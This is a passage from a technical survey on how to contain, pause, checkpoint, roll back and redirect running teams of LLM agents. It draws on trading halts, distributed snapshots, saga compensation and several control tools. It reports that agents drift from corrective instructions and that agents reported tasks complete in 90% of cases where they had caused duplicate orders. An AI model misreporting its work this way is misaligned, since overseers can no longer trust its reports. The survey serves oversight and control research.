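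| What the intervention stopped | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's future outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's fixed team | 15 | 99% |
| Every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Every outside action of a protected kind | 54 | 65% |
| Everything that had used the faulty data, according to the log | 54 | 83% |
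| The cheapest set of switches that blocked the faulty data | 54 | 100% |

The narrow scopes failed because other agents had already read the bad data. Stopping everything downstream in the plan was safe but wasteful, because it also stopped tasks that could have used the data but didn't. Existing frameworks had the same problem. Cancelling the faulty agent through Google's A2A software left 12 of 42 runs clean, and cancelling every agent left all 42 clean but kept none of the work.

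The last row of the table uses a minimum cut. Each available switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), the healthy work it would stop. The controller looks for a set of switches *C* that minimises

Σ<sub>*a*∈*C*</sub> *c*(*a*)

while leaving no path from the tainted agents to any protected action. Suppose the purchasing manager wants to stop wrong orders for an hour, and the buyer also confirms deliveries, which is worth €100 an hour. Pausing the researcher does not block the path, because the buyer already has its quotes. Pausing the buyer blocks it at a cost of €100. Disabling the ordering tool for everyone costs €180, because the restocker stops too. Withdrawing only the buyer's permission to order costs nothing, since all its current orders are wrong. The last option is the minimum cut.

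Zhan and colleagues' controller chooses only switches that can take effect in time. It normally allows 400 milliseconds for a command to arrive and another 50 for planning. If the buyer will submit an order in 300 milliseconds, the controller treats withdrawing the buyer's permission as too late to stop that order and looks for another switch.

The system can guard against late messages by first stopping more than it needs to. It places temporary holds around the affected agents, waits until every site has confirmed them and sent its log, and then releases the holds that the final cut does not require. The median wait was 0.18 seconds. In the main tests, 279 runs completed this wait, and no faulty action followed in any of them.

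Calculating the minimum cut was not always worthwhile. When faults spread moderately, stopping everything that had used the faulty data preserved about as much healthy work, with fewer than half the control messages. When faulty agents kept creating further tasks, this simpler method preserved 54% of the healthy work, while the minimum cut preserved all of it. A designer could reasonably start with the simpler method.

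Most of these runs used scripted agents, but in 161 runs the researchers had language models control real lamps and announcements in four rooms. In every faulted run, a false calendar entry misled the model that read it. Neither method let a wrong command through after the alert. When the fault began with the root planner, the simpler method completely silenced the users' assistant, while the minimum cut let it answer five of six questions correctly.

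The results assume that the alert is genuine, that faulty agents do not try to evade the controls, and that the runtime handles every message and outside action. With 63 agents on 63 logical sites, the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind and only 1 of 22 runs was clean after the alert, so teams as large as Moonshot's would need a faster design.

### What trading halts add

Stock and futures exchanges have the longest record of automatically pausing programs that interact with each other. Their circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far or too fast.

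On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover. Slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010), which has an interest in defending its own safeguard, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this explanation, but we can't know what prices would have done without the pause.

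The pause covered one contract. A second liquidity crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45, and the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. In June the SEC approved a rule requiring exchanges to halt an individual stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, 2010). In 2012 the SEC also approved price limits for individual securities and revised the separate market-wide halts (SEC, *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*). An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

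Halting many parts separately caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. Exchange-traded funds hold baskets of shares, and traders use the prices of those shares to value the fund. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards kept nearly half of the funds' underlying securities from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. The funds kept trading, and their prices plunged, setting off 1,278 halts. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that such funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts. The missing share prices cannot fully explain the plunge, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile.

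The dependency graph can show which other agents in a team need attention when a healthy agent stops. If the buyer guesses prices while the researcher is paused, it could do as much harm as a buyer using wrong quotes. The manager should pause the buyer too, or tell it to wait.

Halting a whole market has its own risk. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, triggering the pause, then reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the mechanism from 8 January.

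Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which trading speeds up as a halt approaches. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) traces it to traders' fear of being unable to sell once the limit is reached. They sell early, which pushes the price towards the limit and gives others the same reason to hurry. In principle, China's thresholds made this worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. But prices might have fallen as fast without the breaker, so the episode alone does not prove the effect.

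*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus among earlier studies on this question. One study of 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000 found a magnet effect near both upper and lower limits, and another found it in Korea. A study of US treasury bond futures found the opposite, with prices tending to reverse. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that countries with strict circuit breakers, including France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest losses in the 1987 crash, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the breakers from other differences between the countries.

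Halts have performed better in simulations, though under narrower conditions. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that halts and price limits with matching settings prevented price falls about equally well in a simulated market. The falls came from mistaken orders, and the rules applied to individual stocks. The paper warns that real prices often fall for other reasons, and that a halt on a whole index can prompt a rush to sell.

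The comparison with AI agents has limits. An exchange handles every trade in its own market, whereas agents may have several ways to achieve the same effect. An exchange can also use public prices as a trigger, but no comparable measure shows whether a researcher's quotes are right. Above all, a trading halt stops transactions but leaves traders free to think and change their orders, so it is more like blocking the ordering tool than pausing the buyer. Blocking the tool also gives agents time to reconsider, but they can use that time to prepare a burst of orders for when it reopens.

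A magnet effect would occur among agents only if they knew about the limit and gained from acting before it took effect. A buyer that is told to fill the shelves and can see its daily spending cap meets both conditions, so it might place its orders early. Hiding the cap would remove the incentive, but the buyer could then no longer plan its spending around the cap.

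## How can a running team be paused and restarted without damaging its work?

An exchange can restart after a trading halt from its own record of every order, but a team of agents has no such record unless its designers build one. Each agent has its own state, and some of the team's work may be in messages that have been sent but not yet received.

### Saving agents at different moments

A runtime that saves agents one after another can produce a combined state that never existed. Suppose the researcher notices its mistake and sends the buyer a corrected quote, with no other quotes waiting. The runtime saves the buyer just before the correction arrives and the researcher just after it sends the correction. When the manager restarts the team from these saved states, the researcher's log lists the correction as sent, so the researcher does not send it again and the buyer keeps ordering the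 wrong product.

Now suppose the runtime saves the researcher's state just before it sends the corrected quote, and the buyer's state just after it places a €400 order based on that quote. After the restart, the researcher sends the quote again because its saved state has no record of sending it, and the buyer may place the same order again.

A cut divides each agent's history into the events before its save and the events after it. *Snapshots of Distributed Systems*, from the CSE138 course notes, says a cut is consistent if, whenever event B is in the snapshot and event A happened before B, A is in the snapshot too. A happened before B if A came earlier in the same agent, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B.

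The second save breaks this condition because it includes the receipt of the correction but not its sending. The first save satisfies the condition, since a message can be sent but not yet received. But a complete snapshot must also contain that message, or the restart will lose it.

### The Chandy and Lamport algorithm

Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) gives a method for recording a consistent state without a shared clock. The method assumes that agents share no memory and communicate over one-way channels. The channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order sent, after any finite delay. The agents also send each other messages called markers, which have no effect on their work.

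1. One agent starts by recording its own state. It then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
2. When a marker reaches an agent that has not yet recorded its state, the agent does so at once and records the marker's channel as empty. It then sends markers along its own outgoing channels, again before any other message.
3. When a marker reaches an agent that has already recorded its state, the agent records that channel's contents. These are the messages that arrived on it after the agent recorded its state and before the marker.

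Suppose the planner starts the snapshot by recording its state and sending markers to the researcher and the restocker, which then record theirs. The researcher sends a marker to the buyer, which records its state and sends a marker to the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper records its state but is still waiting for the restocker's marker. If a cleaning order arrives from the restocker before that marker does, the bookkeeper saves it as a message in transit.

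The method works because channels keep messages in order, so each marker separates the messages sent before the sender's save from those sent after it. For one channel, let *n* be the number of messages sent before the sender's save and *m* the number received before the receiver's save. A consistent state requires

*n* ≥ *m*

and the channel's recorded contents must be messages *m* + 1 to *n*. In the first faulty save, *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, so the snapshot should have contained one message in transit. In the second, *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, which is impossible.

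The starting agent needs a path to every other agent. The planner has one, but if the buyer started, its marker would reach only the bookkeeper. Several agents can also start at once.

Even a correct snapshot may show a state that never occurred. For example, the restocker might record its state and then place an order. If the buyer places an order a second later and then records its state, the snapshot contains the buyer's order but not the restocker's earlier one. This is harmless because neither order depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite sequence. Chandy and Lamport prove that the team could have gone from its state when the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to its state when the snapshot ended.

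The shared supplier spreadsheet violates the assumption that agents share no memory. A designer could treat the spreadsheet as another member of the team, give it its own saved state, and count reads and writes as messages.

### Turning a snapshot into a pause

The algorithm records the team's state but does not stop the agents. The buyer, for example, would save its state, forward the marker and continue ordering. To pause the team, each agent must also start no new work after sending its markers, while the runtime continues to collect messages already in transit. If every agent does this, the team stops in the recorded state.

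Markers must not wait behind unfinished work. At 10:07 in the original example, the buyer has three quotes in its inbox. If it reads its inbox in order, it would not reach a marker that arrives after those quotes until it has placed its 10:12 order. The runtime can avoid this delay by counting a message as received when it enters the inbox and saving the whole inbox along with the buyer's state.

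A pause also requires steps that the algorithm leaves out. The runtime should block the creation of new agents, hold replies that arrive from outside, and wait for each agent to confirm that it has stopped. It should also notify the planner that the buyer is paused, so the planner does not start a replacement.

Tool calls already under way need a separate decision. An immediate freeze stops every agent wherever it is. If the buyer freezes one second after submitting an order, the saved state does not show whether the supplier accepted it. Draining blocks new work and lets current work finish first, so the runtime would wait for the supplier's answer before saving the buyer's state.

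How long draining takes, and how much harm it lets through, depends on what counts as current work. At 10:07, waiting only for open tool calls would probably take seconds. Letting the buyer empty its inbox would take until 10:12 and let all three wrong orders through. Emptying the inbox suits maintenance on a healthy team, but when the work itself is the problem, only tool calls already sent should finish.

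*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) presents a runtime with a boundary that a narrow drain could use. The runtime groups related actions into a transaction. Once every open call has returned, recorded its effect or been cancelled, the orchestrator seals the transaction and the runtime rejects any further additions. A drain based on this idea would also need a time limit, since some calls may never return. After the limit, the controller would have to treat the result of any call still open as unknown.

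A snapshot can help the controller check whether a drain has finished. Once all work has ended and nobody can assign more, this remains true, so it is what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property. If the snapshot contains no unfinished work, the team is finished. Any unfinished work in it shows only that the team was unfinished when the snapshot began, so the controller should take another snapshot later.

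### Resuming from a checkpoint

A checkpoint that contains only the agents' conversations is not enough for a restart. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a system for multi-agent planning, saves three kinds of state: the data that agents are working on, a log of operations with their results and reversing actions, and the dependencies between operations. For the buyer, that means the current quotes, every order with the supplier's reply, and a link from each order to the quote it was based on.

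Part of this record must survive when an agent returns to an earlier state. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request approval again or pay both suppliers.

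Their runtime therefore keeps a separate record that the agent cannot change. This record has to link each call to the action it refers to. Otherwise, the runtime cannot determine whether a restored call to "approve purchase 42" repeats the old approval or needs a new one. They prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if the links differ. The evidence is formal proofs and small executable tests, with no trials on deployed agents.

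Frameworks differ in where they restart. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, documents an "interrupt" function that saves the state and waits indefinitely for an answer. When the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its beginning. Suppose the buyer's step pays a €50 deposit and then requests approval for the rest. When the manager approves, the step starts again and pays a second deposit.

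LangChain recommends putting side effects after the interrupt or in a separate step. Another option is to make them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer objects that splitting a step in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". Nested workflows need particular care because the step that called the interrupted workflow also restarts from its beginning.

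CrewAI, another framework, saves a checkpoint after each completed task by default. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), resuming does not repeat tasks that the checkpoint lists as completed. However, a payment made inside an unfinished task could be repeated. A third framework, CloudWeGo's Eino, reruns interrupted steps, according to its documentation. In the mechanism documented for versions before 0.7.0, the rerun receives an empty input unless the developer saved the original beforehand.

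Several interrupts may be open at once, for example if the buyer and the restocker are both waiting for approval. LangGraph gives each interrupt an identifier, and the resuming program must match each answer to the right identifier. Within a single step, however, LangGraph matches answers by their order. If a step has a question about paint followed by one about brushes, but skips the paint question when it reruns, LangGraph will use the paint answer for the brush question. LangGraph also lets a reviewer edit the saved state before resuming, so the reviewer can use the pause to redirect the agents.

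### Preventing duplicate orders

The standard protection against a repeated payment is a unique request number, also called an idempotency key, which the buyer attaches to its order. The supplier acts on each number at most once and returns the original result if the same number arrives again.

Checking for duplicate transaction numbers fails if a restored agent makes up a new number for the same transaction. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent making transfers through a simulated bank that ran this check. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials where it was restored from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten where it wasn't. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale side effects for every one. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

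In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials with single agents and six simulated services. The table gives results for four models, first under the services' normal rules, where few services accept request numbers, and then with request numbers available for every action that would otherwise be unsafe to repeat.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates under normal rules | Duplicates with request numbers available |
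|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the agent received no reply | 9% | 4% |
| The service acted, but returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Checking the service before trying again works well when only the reply is missing. It fails when the first request is still on its way, because the check finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both arrive. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent this unless there is a known limit on how long a request may take. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of trials.

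Repeating a delayed request with its original number worked far better, producing no duplicates in 432 cases. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the number off the first request or changed it for the second.

In a team, the runtime should therefore assign the number before the order is sent and store it where a restore cannot erase it. If the runtime bases the number on the item in the shopping list, the number would also protect against a duplicate order from a second buyer working from the same list.

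After a restart, the manager should check the supplier's records as well as the buyer's report. In the main set of trials, agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the cases where they had caused a duplicate.

### Reversing effects outside the team

A request number prevents a second order but does not undo the first. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the runtime can always roll back an agent's context by truncating it, but it can only partly reverse changes to the outside world.

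For those changes, designers can use compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment. The saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987, pairs each step *T*<sub>*i*</sub> with a compensating step *C*<sub>*i*</sub>. Chang and Geng apply it to teams of language models. If step *T*<sub>*j*</sub> fails, the system carries out

*C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*−2</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>

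Suppose the buyer reserves €400 of the budget (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and places the order (*T*<sub>2</sub>), but then fails to book a delivery (*T*<sub>3</sub>). The system cancels the order and then releases the €400. If it released the money first, the restocker could spend it before the order was cancelled.

Compensation cannot fully reverse every action. The supplier refuses cancellations after ten minutes, a refund may carry a fee, and nobody can unsend an email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It adds that reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with agents whose actions overlap. For example, if the buyer cancels an order after the bookkeeper has paid for it, somebody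 also has to recover the payment.

It is safer to hold irreversible actions until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps such actions in an outbox until the system has checked the whole task. Atomix does the same for emails and transfers, but lets reversible actions go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails. During a pause, the manager could discard anything still in the outbox. The drawback is that the agent receives only a notice that its action is queued, so it cannot yet use a real reply.

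Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail tasks, giving each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, while six alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint reached 53%, which was not statistically distinguishable from Atomix's result. In a separate test of irreversible actions, Atomix held back all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. That result depends on developers having classified each tool correctly.

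*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes separate software that logs tool calls and handles failures. When a call fails, the software first retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the logged actions. In the paper's hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the plain agents in none. RAC recorded 15 compensating actions, although two cancellations should have been enough.

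With a stronger model, every method failed all three runs of that test. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and the SagaLLM results come from a version that RAC's developers had to repair. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensating action for that tool, which is risky in practice because it would be wrong for email.

Rollback is more reliable when an agent works only on its own files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores a single agent's context and files together, and adds a summary of what the agent learned from the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, this had a higher success rate than continuing or starting again, with both models compared. AgentRewind cannot reverse network requests or changes in outside services. *POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions that an undo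 agent can reverse.

Rollback is still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in only 27 of 435 works. According to a comparison in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recovery still depends on how outside services handle actions they have already received.

### Checking the world before a restart

Even a perfect checkpoint can be out of date by the time the team restarts. Suppose the manager pauses the team at 10:07, cancels the four wrong orders by phone and restarts the team at 13:00. Because the checkpoint predates the cancellations, the bookkeeper's saved accounts still include €1,600 for those orders, and the planner still counts the goods as on their way.

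LangChain advises developers to reread prices, stock and policies after a long interrupt, before any action that changes something. For the purchasing team, the manager should also check the remaining budget, the agents' credentials and any order whose result was unknown when the team paused. Atomix automates part of this by abandoning a waiting transaction if another transaction has since changed something it read. This check misses changes made outside Atomix, such as a new price on the supplier's website.

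If a separate system manages approvals, LangChain recommends treating the signal to resume only as a sign that the operator has returned, and checking the approval itself in that system. A changed order needs a new approval request, so an approval for twelve units at €400 should not let the buyer order twelve at €460.

These checks should come as late as possible. In the laptop model, Zheng, Song and colleagues show that a decision to allow a restore applies only to the record the runtime examined, so the runtime checks the record again just before the change takes effect. The order of restarting also matters. The manager should keep the ordering tool blocked while the bookkeeper corrects its accounts and the researcher collects new quotes. The buyer should then discard its old quotes before the manager unblocks the tool. Otherwise, the buyer's first order could use a price from 10:07.

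## How can a running team be redirected?

A controller may need to change a running team's task, or have one agent redo its part while the others carry on, rather than restart the team on the task it already had. It can redirect the team in five main ways.

| Method | What the controller changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction | The inbox of one agent or of every agent | Everything the agents have already read and done |
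| Edited message | A message from earlier in the run, from which the agents then run again | Effects outside the team |
| Edited plan | The steps, their order or the agent responsible for each | Finished steps, unless they run again |
| Repeated work | One agent's output, which that agent or a replacement produces again | Whatever other agents took from the old output, unless they run again too |
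| Correction attached to a tool result | What one agent reads before its next decision | What the other agents have read |

Suppose the planner asks the researcher at 9:59 for quotes from supplier A. By 10:07 the buyer has placed four €400 orders with A and has three more quotes from A waiting. The manager then learns that A will deliver late and wants to buy from supplier B instead.

The manager could send every agent a new instruction to use B. But if the runtime delivers messages in order of arrival, the buyer will get the three waiting quotes first and place three more orders with A before it reads the instruction. Sending the instruction only to the researcher would be worse, because the planner would still have A in its plan and could ask for A's quotes again later.

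Alternatively, the manager could edit the 9:59 message to name B. The runtime returns every agent to its state just before that message, and the team runs again from there. The three waiting quotes disappear, but the four orders with A still exist. The restored bookkeeper has no record of them and the planner still counts the goods as missing, so the team will buy the goods again from B. To prevent this, the manager has to cancel the four orders, the first by 10:10, or mention them in the edited message.

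### Sending a new instruction

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a single web agent copes with a changed request, using 165 tasks in five web environments, including a shop, a forum and a map. In each task, the agent first worked on an incomplete or mistaken request. The researchers then replayed that run up to 60% of its length and inserted a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. They wrote each message so that the right answer depended on it.

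When a message added a missing requirement partway through a task, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. In comparison runs that never received the requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 22 of the 165 tasks (13%), so it clearly used the new information. The results do not show how well it would have done with the full request from the start. Newer models may do better.

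Adapting took more text but hardly any more actions. The average number of actions per task changed by less than one for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 1,700 more tokens (units of text) per task, and the increase was largest, about 2,600 tokens, on tasks it failed both with and without the message.

An agent that accepts an instruction may later stop following it. *AgentTether* measured this in 173 runs by single agents on customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. Each agent had already failed its task once and was starting again with written guidance on what to do differently. A run counted as compliant until the agent first broke a directive in the guidance. Compliance was 99% at the start, 71% by the fifth tool call and below 50% by the thirteenth. In banking, which had the longest tasks, it fell below 50% by the eighth call.

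If the buyer drifted at the overall rate and made one tool call per order, it would have an even chance of relapsing within about 26 minutes. An instruction to use B therefore also needs a hook on the ordering tool to block orders to A.

### Editing earlier messages

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for redirecting whole teams of agents. Before building it, the researchers interviewed five Microsoft developers with experience of multi-agent systems. The developers found it hard to read conversations of 50 to 100 or more long messages. They also had no good way to interrupt a team and correct it mid-run, and they had to restart from the beginning to test any change to an agent's settings.

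AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the runtime processes each message. A user can pause the team, step through the waiting messages, and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. The user can also edit an old message, which restores the saved states from that moment and starts a separate branch of the conversation. The restoration is approximate. A web-browsing agent returns to the same page and scroll position, but the programs running on that page do not return to their earlier state.

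The study used a team of five agents, made up of an orchestrator and four others that wrote code, ran it, read files and browsed the web. The team had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season, and which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from east to west. It got both answers wrong, after 71 and 90 messages.

Six participants had 15 minutes to find the errors in each of these runs. They examined one run with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version that could not reset messages. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but the participants described the errors equally well with either version. With AGDebugger, they read for about ten minutes before trying an edit. The purchasing team's buyer spends €2,000 in that time, so a manager should pause the buyer before starting to read.

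Eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, such as telling the web agent to sort a table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan, for example by switching from web searches to code.

Only two of the eight participants got the right answer, and both had edited messages near the start of the run. The others often could not tell whether an edit had done anything, partly because a language model may respond differently to the same message. A late edit can also have less influence because the earlier messages still contain the old approach, and its effects may not appear until several messages later. One frustrated participant used capital letters to stop an agent from summarising a whole page.

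Some edits failed because participants did not know how an agent worked. The web agent carried out one step per instruction, so asking it to visit three websites before replying could not work. No participant changed the agents' settings, apparently for fear of breaking something.

Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to see whether the result holds. A user should also re-run the original message unedited, which AGDebugger allows. If the team succeeds in two of ten unedited runs and eight of ten edited ones, the edit probably helped. This test is practical for questions about baseball, but twenty runs of the purchasing team would place twenty sets of orders unless the ordering tool were simulated.

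The study had no such comparison, although the agent team consistently failed both questions on its own. It had eight participants from one company and only two questions, so it is better evidence of how people edit than of how often editing works.

### Editing the shared plan

In a long conversation, an outdated instruction may be hard to find among dozens of messages. A shared plan puts the current instructions in one place and shows which steps depend on which. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a system built around such a plan. Its planner creates a graph of steps and assigns each one to an agent for code, mathematics, search or common sense. Users can run a single step, inspect its output and change the plan before continuing.

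AMBIPOM classifies every change by mode, scope and level. The mode is either written feedback that the planner interprets or a direct edit to the graph. The scope is either the whole plan or a selected part. The level is either a single operation, such as deleting a step, or a compound one, such as merging several steps. To change the supplier, the manager could write "use B instead of A" as feedback on the whole plan, or open the researcher's step and replace the name by hand.

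When a user gives written feedback Δ on a whole plan *P*<sub>0</sub>, the planner writes a new plan:

*P*′ = planner(*P*<sub>0</sub>, Δ)

When the user selects a part *S*<sub>0</sub>, the planner rewrites only that part:

*P*′ = planner(*S*<sub>0</sub>, Δ) ⊕ (*P*<sub>0</sub> ∖ *S*<sub>0</sub>)

The symbol ⊕ means the software fits the new part back into the unchanged remainder. This works only if the new part accepts the same inputs and produces the same outputs as the old one.

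Thirteen people from one research lab used AMBIPOM to revise plans, some of them faulty, for eight questions. They had the full system for four questions and a simpler version for the other four, with written feedback on the whole plan and single edits by hand. They reached the right answer 71% of the time with the simpler version and 64% with the full one. The difference is four answers out of 52 per version, too few to show that the extra tools did harm, but the tools did not improve accuracy as expected. Participants found direct edits less tiring with the full system, rating the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 4.4. As sessions went on, they trusted the automatic edits more and checked the results less.

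He and colleagues also tested the planner without users. They made 1,150 faulty plans by damaging 200 sound ones, and gave the planner a written instruction for each repair. They then ran the repaired plans for a set of mathematics problems.

| How the planner made the repair | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84.0% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan for reference | 65.7% |
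| Wrote a list of single edits for the software to apply | 55.3% |
| Rewrote the selected part without seeing the rest | 54.5% |

These percentages leave out repairs that produced no usable plan, which happened with 53 of the 250 lists of edits.

Rewriting only part of the plan worked well when the change stayed within one step. If a step needed a new description, 90% of the answers were correct after a partial rewrite, compared with 86% after a full rewrite. But if the plan lacked a step, a partial rewrite gave only 13% correct answers, compared with 86% for a full rewrite. Showing the planner the whole plan raised the 13% to 38%. Partial rewrites have the advantage of leaving every other step alone, whereas full rewrites sometimes changed a few steps that were already right.

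These methods differed in their instructions as well as their scope. The instructions for whole-plan repairs gave the number of the step to change, while those for partial repairs referred only to the selected region. The planner ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and made each repair before the plan started. The results suggest that the purchasing manager should edit a single step to change a supplier's name, but ask for a new plan if supplier B also requires an extra step, such as a credit check. Either way, somebody has to make sure that an agent already at work receives the new version.

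### Correcting agents automatically

*AgentTether* and *MAS-Gate* both use programs to make corrections during a run.

*AgentTether* helps a single agent retry a task it has failed. After the failure, it builds a graph of the agent's steps, marks the unusual ones, and has a language model write guidance for the next attempt. Because agents drift away from such guidance, it also supervises the new attempt in three stages:

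1. **Check.** After each tool call, and before accepting a written reply, the software looks for signs of trouble. These are an identical call repeated, an action far removed from the goal, an unexpected destructive action, and a required correction that the agent has still not made.
2. **Decide.** It intervenes only when a check has produced evidence, and leaves a gap between interventions. It stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections.
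3. **Inject.** It appends a correction to the tool's result. If the agent is about to end with an unsuitable reply, the software instead inserts a message in the user's name and sends the agent back to work.

If the buyer in the purchasing example used a tool to open one of A's old quotes, the runtime could append a note that A is no longer an approved supplier and that the buyer should wait for B's price. The buyer would then not have to remember an instruction from an hour earlier.

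The agent first attempted 261 tasks and failed 123. It then had up to three more attempts at each failed task. It completed 53 of them by retrying without help, 74 with guidance at the start of each attempt, and 85 with both guidance and live corrections. With live corrections, it completed 16 tasks that it failed with guidance alone, but failed five that it completed with guidance alone. The gain from live corrections was statistically clear only in banking, where the corresponding numbers were 13 and three.

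The software intervened about 29 times per task in the three lost banking tasks, compared with about 11 times in the rescued ones. Repeated warnings around a necessary action seem to have made the agent keep replanning instead of carrying it out. The test also assumes that somebody knows which tasks failed, and its designers leave repairing teams of agents to future work.

In *MAS-Gate*, Lin and colleagues train a small language model, the Editor, to redirect a team of agents. The Editor acts after one agent finishes and before any other agent reads the output. It can leave the run alone, have the agent try again, or attach a note to the output. It can also rerun an earlier agent and everything that depended on its work, give guidance to an agent that has not started, or add a new subtask. It may intervene only once per run.

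The training compares a run in which the Editor made a change *a* with a run of the same task that was identical up to that point but had no change. The reward for the change is

*r*(*a*) = *c*(τ<sup>*a*</sup>) − *c*(τ<sup>0</sup>) + β[*Ī*(τ<sup>*a*</sup>) − *Ī*(τ<sup>0</sup>)] − λ*C*(*a*)

Here τ<sup>*a*</sup> is the edited run and τ<sup>0</sup> the unedited one. The score *c* measures success at the task, *Ī* is the average contribution of the agents, and *C*(*a*) is a fixed penalty for that type of change. The weights β and λ set how much *Ī* and *C*(*a*) count. If the unedited run was already correct, a change cannot improve the task score but still incurs the penalty, which discourages the Editor from changing good runs.

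An agent's contribution is *I* = *U*(1 + *K*). *U* is positive if the agent's output raises the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer, and negative if the output lowers it. *K* increases with how much the next agents take from the output and with the number of other agents downstream. A large negative *I* therefore marks an error that probably spread. The calculation requires the correct answer, which the Editor needs only during training.

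Teams with the trained Editor averaged 47.9% across six benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for the same kind of team without any intervention. The best rival method, which changes which agents work together, reached 44.2%. Two general models were instructed to act as editors but not trained for it. They had the same six options at the same moments as the trained Editor, but their teams scored 33.5% and 34.1%, well below teams with no editor.

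Lin and colleagues left out a benchmark with long exchanges and many tool calls because it did not suit the paired comparison. The purchasing team's work would be hard to include for the same reason.

### Reaching every affected decision

All these methods depend on mid-trace steerability, which is how well a correction works when it is made partway through a run. The correction has to apply to the decision that caused the problem and to every later decision based on it. For the change of supplier, the first decision is the planner's request for A's quotes, and the quotes, the orders and the bookkeeper's entries all follow from it.

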